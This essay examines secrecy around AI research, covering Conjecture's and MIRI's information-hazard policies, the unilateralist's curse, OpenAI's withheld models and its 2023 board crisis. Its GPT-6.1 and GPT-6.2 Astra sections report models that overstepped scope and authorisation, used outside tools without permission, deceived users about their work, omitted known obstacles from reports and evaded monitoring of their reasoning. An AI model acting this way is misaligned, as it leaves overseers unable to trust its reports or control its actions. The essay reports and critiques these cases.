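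Even when staff honestly acknowledge that a secret project exists, a listener should hardly become more worried about AI. Conjecture starts a project as secret if it could conceivably advance AI capabilities, so many of its secrets may be harmless. This helps keep staff who follow the policy from winning attention by hinting at a frightening discovery, but it also makes the policy a poor way to warn anyone. One reader on LessWrong, an internet forum popular with alignment researchers, asked how to convince a friend that AGI was near when the discussion would centre on AI capabilities. The policy offers no good way to do this, because the most persuasive evidence might be what staff cannot share.

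### The unilateralist's curse

An organisation that keeps a discovery secret achieves little if someone else publishes it. Suppose ten groups independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Even after careful thought, each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes.

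Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If each of *N* groups errs with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Conjecture's figures on leaks follow from the same arithmetic. In the model, every group wants to benefit everyone but estimates the value of publishing with some random error. The problem arises even if the groups are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

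The paper gives the hydrogen bomb as an example. By the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was harmful.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel out the effect. In the example of ten groups, each would have to reduce its error rate from 10% to about 1% to bring the overall risk back to 10%. In one version of their model, a single decision-maker should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. With four decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is above 1, the size of the typical error in the estimates.

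Groups could also consult each other. If a group published only when at least one other group also favoured it, the risk in the example would fall from 65% to 26%. However, a group may have to reveal its discovery to consult anyone about it, which could be what it is trying to avoid. The 65% figure also assumes the groups make their mistakes independently. Alignment researchers read the same essays and often know each other, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the risk would be only 10%.

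The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse, when each member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues cite the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Conjecture's requirement that every project member agree to publication creates the same problem. If each of ten members has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful paper, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them blocks it. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that, under this policy, a secret also becomes harder to open up as more people learn it. Because publication is irreversible, these obstacles are acceptable for information that might be catastrophic, but not for the many ideas that are secret only because they might conceivably matter.

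### Criticism from inside and outside

In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, criticised its secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). Her account mostly describes events from 2017, before the policy became public. She recalled that many colleagues worked on secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. Researchers were not even supposed to ask each other what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to talk to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

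Taylor also said that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, on the grounds that discussing this would speed up its arrival. If so, the secrecy extended beyond technical results to general opinions about the future. In a second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021), she objected that MIRI's security practices hid the information needed to judge whether those practices were necessary. This affected MIRI's own researchers as well as the public, since researchers could not tell whether a colleague's project was dangerous if they could not ask about it.

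Both posts are largely about a mental health crisis that Taylor attributed partly to her time at MIRI, and many replies disputed its causes. Soares responded to the second post in the LessWrong comments under *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* (2021). He wrote that many of her claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He remembered the researchers themselves arguing at length about what should be private. By his account, project leaders could keep their results and directions secret, but it was less clear whether they could also hide who was working with whom. He said he had told people to come to him if they had trouble, so that everyone could get back to work. Taylor replied that she remembered hearing about the rule at a meeting as an instruction from above, whoever had wanted it.

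Other commenters accused Taylor of presenting her own inferences as facts, and one thought her summaries of what people had said were more likely than not to misrepresent them. She acknowledged that nobody's memory is perfect and admitted an error about another matter, so her account of people's motives deserves some caution. The two versions are closer on the practical arrangements, since both describe researchers who were unsure what they could ask each other and had to turn to an executive for help.

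A researcher on a later confidential project with Soares used rough numbers to explain such secrecy. If the team had only a small chance of success, and sharing its ideas carried a 15% risk of greatly advancing AI capabilities whether or not the project succeeded, openness could make the whole project harmful. The researcher added that it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters. As the project went on, the researcher came to want less secrecy, partly to get feedback on the team's ideas.

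On LessWrong, one commenter made a more practical complaint about Conjecture's policy, warning that a coordinator with great power over a project but little contact with it tends to slow it down. A team might finish two months late because it had to wait for permission to consult a colleague. The commenter wanted the coordinator to be required to answer very quickly whenever a team was waiting.

Conjecture had defended some delay in advance. If a member of a secret project meets someone at a social event who has a relevant idea, they must still go through the approval process, even if they may never get another chance to talk. Conjecture calls this delay "a feature and not a bug". That makes sense for a conversation with a stranger, but is much less convincing for one with a colleague in the same office who has signed the same non-disclosure agreement.

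Another objection came from an online discussion of shared guidelines for alignment research, where one participant argued that it would be unwise to decide what to withhold without input from the wider AI research community, whose work the rules would affect. The researcher who had proposed the guidelines replied that they were only for alignment researchers' own work. The researcher added that most AI researchers did not share this view of the risk, and that they were the people to withhold information from.

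The reply fairly defends keeping particular results from other AI researchers, but it does not show that alignment researchers alone should judge how much secrecy is justified. People who never see a secret can still say how long it should last and whether someone without a stake in the project should review it. They might also have noticed that Conjecture consulted its trusted outsiders about publishing but not about keeping secrets.

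### Published rules since then

Conjecture still had its rules on its website in September 2025, as *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), with nearly the same text. One passage now gives the coordinator's line of succession by job title, though another still uses the original first names. The company removed the names of possible outside advisers. It also removed a note saying it would write better guidance on assigning levels after some months of experience, but did not add any new guidance.

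Conjecture also still promises to review the policy every quarter, but publishes no results of those reviews alongside it. In 2022 a LessWrong reader asked for an update after six months, but noted that the company might be unable to give one without leaking something. It could probably publish a few figures safely, such as how many projects it had opened up and how long that took. But even that would conflict with its wish to hide the number of secret projects, so outsiders cannot tell whether it ever releases what it no longer needs to hide.

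Anthropic has described its approach in much less detail. According to a statement quoted on LessWrong, it regards no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI progress, and has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The commenter who quoted the statement observed that the procedure did not seem very public. Outsiders therefore know that a review exists, but not who conducts it or how often it stops a publication.

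The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 reporting tiers are more specific about who should receive which results, but they cover only biological safety tests. In biosecurity, where people have worried about dangerous information for longer, one critic of excessive secrecy has suggested a written manual and a hotline, so that newcomers unsure whether they could discuss something could ask a trusted person in confidence. The critic worried that without clear guidance people become steadily more reluctant to talk, and avoid even the discussions that would make everyone safer.

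## OpenAI's withheld models: GPT-2, the details of GPT-4, and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has withheld three things partly or wholly on safety grounds: GPT-2 in 2019, the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The fears about GPT-2 proved largely wrong, although OpenAI deserves credit for investigating them and reporting what it found. Nobody can test its safety reason for withholding GPT-4's details, because it also had a commercial reason to do so. The decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most convincing of the three because it put sales at risk, but OpenAI gave up less than the headlines suggested.

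### GPT-2 and the staged release

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word and can therefore write text). The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training, and OpenAI had trained it on about 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it could often write several more paragraphs in a plausible newspaper style.

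In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it maliciously, to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. It published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but not the training data or training code. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

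OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. Meanwhile, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible they found text from the larger versions.

| Release date (2019) | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step, from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion, raised the score by only 0.19, so most of the model's ability to convince readers was already public before the full release in November. In an earlier experiment, two of the partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, found that 72% of one group judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real *New York Times* article. The original worry about fake news was therefore reasonable.

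Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would flag 95 of the machine-written articles and 495 of the human-written ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

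When OpenAI released the full model on November 5, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. It had seen people discuss misusing GPT-2 on public forums but had not found them doing it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this discussion had declined by the May release. That looks like a mild attention hazard, in which the announcement drew people's interest only briefly.

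The absence of misuse could mean that the secrecy had worked, but other people had copied the model in the meantime. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the chief executive of Conjecture, announced that he had trained his own version with 1.5 billion parameters and would publish it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On August 22 two master's students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a version that performed about as well as the original on most tests. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

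This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one group willing to release a model was enough to make the others' restraint irrelevant. It is also a rough test of OpenAI's fear. Anyone could download a comparable model for more than two months before the official release, and OpenAI still found no strong evidence of misuse. The test is imperfect, because fewer people knew about the students' version and well-run disinformation is hard to spot. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's secrecy prevented a wave of fake news.

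### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many AI researchers objected immediately. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while preventing others from reproducing it. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before the announcement, so newspaper readers heard that it might be too dangerous to release, while most specialists could not examine it.

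OpenAI also stood to gain from the attention. It was still a nonprofit in February 2019, but in March it created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft announced an investment of $1 billion. The timing does not show that OpenAI invented the danger to raise money. But OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it lost no revenue by withholding the model, and it may even have benefited, because the warning was a sign to investors that it had built something powerful.

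Withholding GPT-2 can be defended as practice for more dangerous models, and it is better to practise on a model that turns out to be harmless. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" from the beginning, admitted that it was unsure whether the decision was right, and argued that the field would eventually need rules about what to publish. Leahy gave much the same reason for keeping his copy private. He argued that someone would one day build a dangerous model, and that researchers should have habits of restraint before then.

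The details mostly support this defence. OpenAI set a date for its next report and met it. It gave outside researchers access to the model and published their results even when they made its original fear look excessive. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to do this tedious work. The rehearsal also had some influence. Other groups adopted staged release, and Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 applied a similar idea to a far more capable model.

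But if OpenAI would have withheld GPT-2 just for practice, the decision to withhold it was weak evidence that the model was dangerous. Many researchers remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm, which made it easier to dismiss later warnings. OpenAI could have avoided some of this problem by saying more prominently that this particular model probably posed only a modest risk.

### GPT-4: two reasons for one silence

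OpenAI never released its next model, GPT-3, for download. From 2020 it sold access over the internet, explaining that this would bring in money and let it cut off abusive users. Both reasons were sound, but from then on the cautious decision was often also the one that suited the company's business.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, contained many test results but no details of the model's size, architecture (its internal design), hardware, training computation, training method or dataset construction. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". The company did not say which reason applied to which omission.

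The safety reason is somewhat plausible, since the same fear of speeding up AI led MIRI and Conjecture to keep their research secret. But a company with no safety concern would also keep such details from its competitors, and the same is true of Conjecture's training methods.

Some made-up figures show how little a listener can infer from the silence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the details are dangerous, and that OpenAI would withhold all dangerous details and, because of its competitors, 95% of harmless ones. A listener who learns that OpenAI has withheld the details should raise the estimate of danger only from 20% to 21%. If a developer with nothing to sell withheld all dangerous details but only 5% of harmless ones, the same silence would raise the estimate to 83%.

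OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that month that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding GPT-4's details, though he expected this to change as models became more powerful. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop and that many others wanted to do the same. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly in its early years, because it would make no sense to give away a technology as potent as AGI.

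A third reason may have been that the training data could expose OpenAI to copyright claims. Sutskever said that the company kept its data secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. When The Verge asked whether he could rule out pirated material in the data, he did not reply. His silence is not an admission, but outsiders could not tell whether the company's concern was legal, commercial or about safety. Ben Schmidt, of the company Nomic AI, complained that people who cannot see a model's training data cannot judge where the model is likely to be biased or unreliable.

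OpenAI could have made the safety reason easier to test by explaining each omission separately. A rough parameter count, for example, would not obviously help anyone cause harm, while details of a new training method might. It could also have shown everything to experts who did not work for competitors, since that would have done it little commercial harm. In the report, it did promise further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. But unlike in 2019, it named no recipients and set no date. OpenAI's staff knew the details, but its exit agreements made public criticism risky for former employees.

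The best evidence about OpenAI's priorities is probably in the system card, a document about GPT-4's risks that accompanied the report. OpenAI had asked expert forecasters how it could avoid speeding up a race between AI companies. They suggested delaying the release by another six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3. Both measures would have reduced OpenAI's sales or the attention it received. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-4 by more than six months to test and adjust it, but it did not wait another six. Withholding the technical details, by contrast, protected its lead. OpenAI may still have cared about safety, but a precaution that also served its commercial interests is little evidence that it did.

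The case for secrecy also weakened with time. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a model it considered comparable to GPT-4, and disclosed its architecture and the amount of computation used to train it. Anyone could now read how to build a model of that quality, but OpenAI still did not publish its own account. Danger can hardly have been the main reason by then, though OpenAI might still have wanted to protect methods it was using in newer models.

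OpenAI handled the risk differently in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a determined attacker might achieve. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model that fell short of the company's "High" threshold in both fields, and was only slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI ran the test itself, and a better-equipped attacker might get further. But outside experts reviewed the method, and the paper reported measured results rather than a general warning about misuse. Independent researchers could also test the conclusion on the released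 model.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to the flagship model it had launched 25 days earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She said it also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones, and Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks.

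Most of the other details come from an interview Jain gave to the *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the newspaper at length in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. According to the newspaper's report, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests and was more often deceptive about what it had done. It would also go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Jain promised an investigation into the cause.

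Some coverage went further than Jain did. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* attributes to the news agency AFP the claim that the model "often ignored instructions", but Jain's statement to CBS gives no frequencies. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives failure rates for "Astra" in the same passage as the cancellation, including 2.4% on a safety test of computer use. These rates almost certainly belong to the released GPT-6 Astra, but a reader could easily take them for the results that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and wonder why such low rates led to a cancellation.

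Jain thus disclosed the type of failure and its direction, but the press accounts of her remarks contain no scores. OpenAI had been much more specific about the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. *Safety overview* (2026) added that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

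Jain could have given GPT-6.1 Astra's score on the same test without creating an information hazard. Unlike the toxin's sequence, which might have helped a poisoner, a failure rate would not help anyone misuse a model they cannot obtain. Outsiders would have learned whether the model strayed in 1% of cases or 30%. Either would be a regression from zero, but 1% would suggest a very strict standard and 30% an alarming model.

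Most of the people who could check the decision at the time worked for OpenAI. In its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI cites the cancellation as an example of holding back a model to meet its standards. It says its internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is more than one manager's judgement, but neither body is an outside reviewer.

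On the day the cancellation became public, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its guidelines cover investigations of misaligned behaviour and, in Mowshowitz's summary, public disclosure afterwards. Such a disclosure about GPT-6.1 Astra, with the test results and the cause, would be the obvious way to support Jain's claim.

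### What the cancellation cost

Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, and only a company with a faulty model avoids complaints and lawsuits by doing so, which should deter companies from falsely claiming that a model is faulty. Florida was already suing OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly released unsafe products, so releasing a model that its own safety staff had criticised would have been especially risky.

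The GPT-6.1 announcement was also unflattering to OpenAI. Companies often drop disappointing products without explaining why, and they rarely volunteer that one of them was deceptive. The GPT-2 announcement had implied that OpenAI's work was almost too good, but the GPT-6.1 announcement implied that its latest training had made a model worse. A company seeking admiration would be more likely to invent a story like the one about GPT-2.

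However, OpenAI gave up less than it first appears by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day it still gave customers a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it claimed nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at coding, computer use and professional work for a fifth of the price. It also kept the base model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and planned to train it further for future versions. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as a model for complex professional work that, by OpenAI's account, outperformed Anthropic's strongest Fable model on one benchmark.

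OpenAI's customers therefore got their flagship update about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October it would have launched. GPT-2's full release took nearly nine months, but the wait lost OpenAI no sales. Even seven weeks without a new flagship can matter a great deal to a company competing with Anthropic for business customers, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of the commercial harm it does.

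### Other possible motives

OpenAI may have thought GPT-6.1 Astra was a bad product. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the decision to withhold the model was in the normal course of business and that it would not have been good for users. This is compatible with Jain's explanation, because people do not want to pay for an assistant that hides what it has done. Unlike OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy about GPT-4, the commercial and safety motives here depend on the same defect, and neither would have applied if the model had behaved well. The decision can therefore be strong evidence that the defect was real, even if OpenAI was thinking mainly of its customers.

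Political motives are more troublesome, because OpenAI could have had them even if the model had no serious defect. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports the decision alongside other bad news for the company. OpenAI was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, and on the same Monday it apologised for breaking into Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was due to have lunch with President Trump and other AI executives the next day. A well-publicised cancellation could help the company argue that it could restrain itself without a court order.

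OpenAI had also just paused training of its most powerful models, after one of them got around the limits on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that the model in that incident was not GPT-6.1 Astra. The incident is therefore not evidence for Jain's claim about the cancelled model, though it may have made her colleagues more willing to listen to her.

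OpenAI was also under less pressure to sell than usual. Two weeks earlier, Altman had ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing safety, so the company did not have to impress new shareholders that autumn. This makes the cancellation slightly weaker evidence of a grave problem. However, OpenAI could have gained the political benefits from almost any cautious gesture, and most would have meant giving up less than a flagship release. The most likely explanation is that the tests did show the model getting worse, and that the timing made the decision easier to take and more useful to announce.

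### The successor's record

GPT-6.2 Astra gives outsiders some evidence about how strict OpenAI's standard was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from the model's system card that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

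Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. In September Jain objected that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. Seven weeks later OpenAI released a model that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at describing its own work, at least in this respect. The new fault may have been much milder, or the improvement in staying within scope may have outweighed it. It is also possible that OpenAI lowered its standard because cancelling a second flagship would have done it too much harm.

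OpenAI at least disclosed the regression in GPT-6.2 Astra at launch, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". But outsiders would need scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to tell whether the company had fixed the problem or decided to tolerate it.

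## OpenAI in 2023 and 2024: an unexplained dismissal and silenced former staff

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it, but would not say what he had misled it about. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the directors agreed to take him back. In May 2024 a journalist revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticise it or lose the equity they had already earned. The directors' silence mostly protected a source and their own plan, and the exit terms protected OpenAI's reputation. Neither kind of secrecy was needed to keep dangerous information from the public.

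### Five days without an explanation

Four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. According to Brockman's account, quoted in Fortune (2023), Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday night to arrange a call and told him at noon on Friday that the board was firing him. In that day's announcement, OpenAI (2023) said a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples and did not identify the subject of those communications.

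Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, later testified that the directors "could have explained to me what are the incidents", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. GeekWire reports that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and set about bringing Altman back, so two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming company Twitch. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts that Shear then threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

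Fortune (2023) reported that investors had received no warning and that some considered suing the directors. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* that more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Sutskever signed too, and wrote on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

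Sutskever probably did not retract his accusation when he changed sides, although he appeared to. In Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026), he explains that he feared the company would otherwise "be destroyed". He still thought Altman had been dishonest. Outsiders in 2023 did not know what the accusation was, so they could not tell whether he had stopped believing it or only regretted its consequences.

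Sutskever also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would not survive without Altman. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Her position was defensible for the director of a charity whose stated duty was to humanity, but she was asking employees to risk their jobs for evidence they could not see. On November 21 the directors agreed to Altman's return under a new board.

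### What the directors knew

Most of the evidence came out through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). By then, several people involved in the dismissal had testified about it.

Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. At the independent directors' request, he put it into a 52-page memo, where he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. For example, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media,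 according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Altman denied the accusation in his testimony and put some of the trouble down to misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

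None of this was an information hazard. Nobody could have used the story of ChatGPT's launch to hurt anyone. The directors kept quiet for other reasons. Sutskever sent them a self-deleting copy of the memo because he feared it would leak, and he did not tell Altman about the discussions because he expected Altman to find a way to make them disappear.

The directors also had a source to protect. Sutskever testified that most of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, who was by then publicly working for Altman's return. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that the directors felt unable to reveal her role. Employees might have changed their minds if they had known that their interim chief executive had supplied much of the evidence, but the board thought it had to keep this secret.

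Lawyers may have contributed to the trouble. According to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever criticised his colleagues' haste and inexperience and the legal advice they had accepted. Experts cited in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the likelier cause.

Secrecy also protected the memo from criticism that it probably deserved. Sutskever had relied on Murati's word for much of it and had not spoken to several of the people it named. In one section he accused Altman of misreporting what an OpenAI lawyer had said about sending the GPT-4 Turbo model to the company's internal safety board. In 2025 Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the board. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

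Murati had firsthand knowledge. According to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026), she testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. This was apparently the same episode. The allegation was therefore stronger than the memo's sourcing suggested, but an outside reader in 2023 would have had to interview Murati to learn this.

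### Whether the cause was safety

The board had not named a category of misconduct, so other people offered their own explanations. Anonymous sources immediately told Bloomberg that a dispute over AI safety was central to the dismissal. A week later, Musk publicly asked what Sutskever had seen at OpenAI that scared him so much (Fortune, 2023). Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery, known as Q*, but a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

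People who had been briefed denied the theory early on. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff the day after the dismissal that it had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Shear wrote that no specific disagreement over safety had caused it. Toner said much the same in December, in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), but declined to discuss details. These denials were basically right, but they did not stop the speculation, because they came with no more evidence than the original accusation.

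The new board promised an investigation. Two of its directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw it and hired the law firm WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of their findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. The firm said it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

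The lawyers also concluded that the November announcement had accurately stated the board's reasons. That clears the directors of inventing a pretext, but the summary contains no explicit finding on whether Altman had misled them. WilmerHale had the access that an outside reviewer needs, but it reported to a committee of the company, and that committee decided what to publish. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence. Even so, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word about a dispute over whether its chief executive had told the truth.

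The testimony mostly supports the finding about safety, but suggests it is narrower than it first appears. No director has testified that they believed a particular model was about to cause a disaster. But if Murati is right, Altman made a false statement about a safety review, which concerns both trust and safety. McCauley testified that the board's ability to oversee the company was in doubt just when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". The directors seem to have feared that they would be unable to recognise a dangerous model later, because they could not rely on what Altman told them.

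### Why the announcement failed

The board announced only that a serious problem existed. Outsiders could not tell whether it concerned a dangerous model, missing money or office politics, and each would have called for a different response. For example, Microsoft might have wanted to stop using a dangerous model, but would have had no reason to do so over a quarrel between directors and their chief executive.

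Dismissing a successful chief executive is very damaging, but the prospect of that damage could deter directors from making a false claim only if they expected to suffer it themselves. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. The independent directors also held no equity in OpenAI. This was meant to keep their judgement free of financial interests, but it left most of the financial loss to the people they were trying to persuade.

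The most obvious remedy was to give the file to someone both staff and investors trusted, such as a retired judge, before announcing anything. The reviewer could have interviewed Murati in confidence and then stated publicly that the evidence was substantial, concerned false statements to directors, and did not involve imminent danger from any model. That would have kept her name confidential and ended the rumours about Q*. Sutskever feared that Altman would have a chance to stop the process, but Altman need not have known about the review until it was over.

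A private review might not have saved the dismissal. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so they had good reason to want Altman back whatever he had told the board. The reviewer might also have sided with him. WilmerHale saw far more evidence than the public did and still did not think his removal was necessary. But if the case was that weak, the directors would have been better off learning this from a private reviewer than from a staff revolt.

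### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI's staff had some protection from the board's mistakes because they could threaten to leave together, but employees who left one at a time had much less power. Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (Vox, May 17, 2024) that departing employees faced an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the agreement existed.

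The company enforced this through equity. OpenAI paid staff partly in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of future profits. A unit vests once an employee has worked long enough to earn it, and employees normally expect to keep vested equity when they leave. OpenAI's documents required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested units. The release contained the promise not to disparage the company.

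OpenAI kept its leverage over former employees even after they signed. The units had no open market, so former employees could usually sell them only when OpenAI organised a sale, and OpenAI could decide who took part. Documents that Vox published the following week showed that the company had given some people only seven days to sign. Someone who asked for more time could therefore risk most of their savings.

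Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left its governance team in April 2024. He estimated that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal made his criticism of the company unusually credible, since few people would give up that much to spread a complaint they did not believe.

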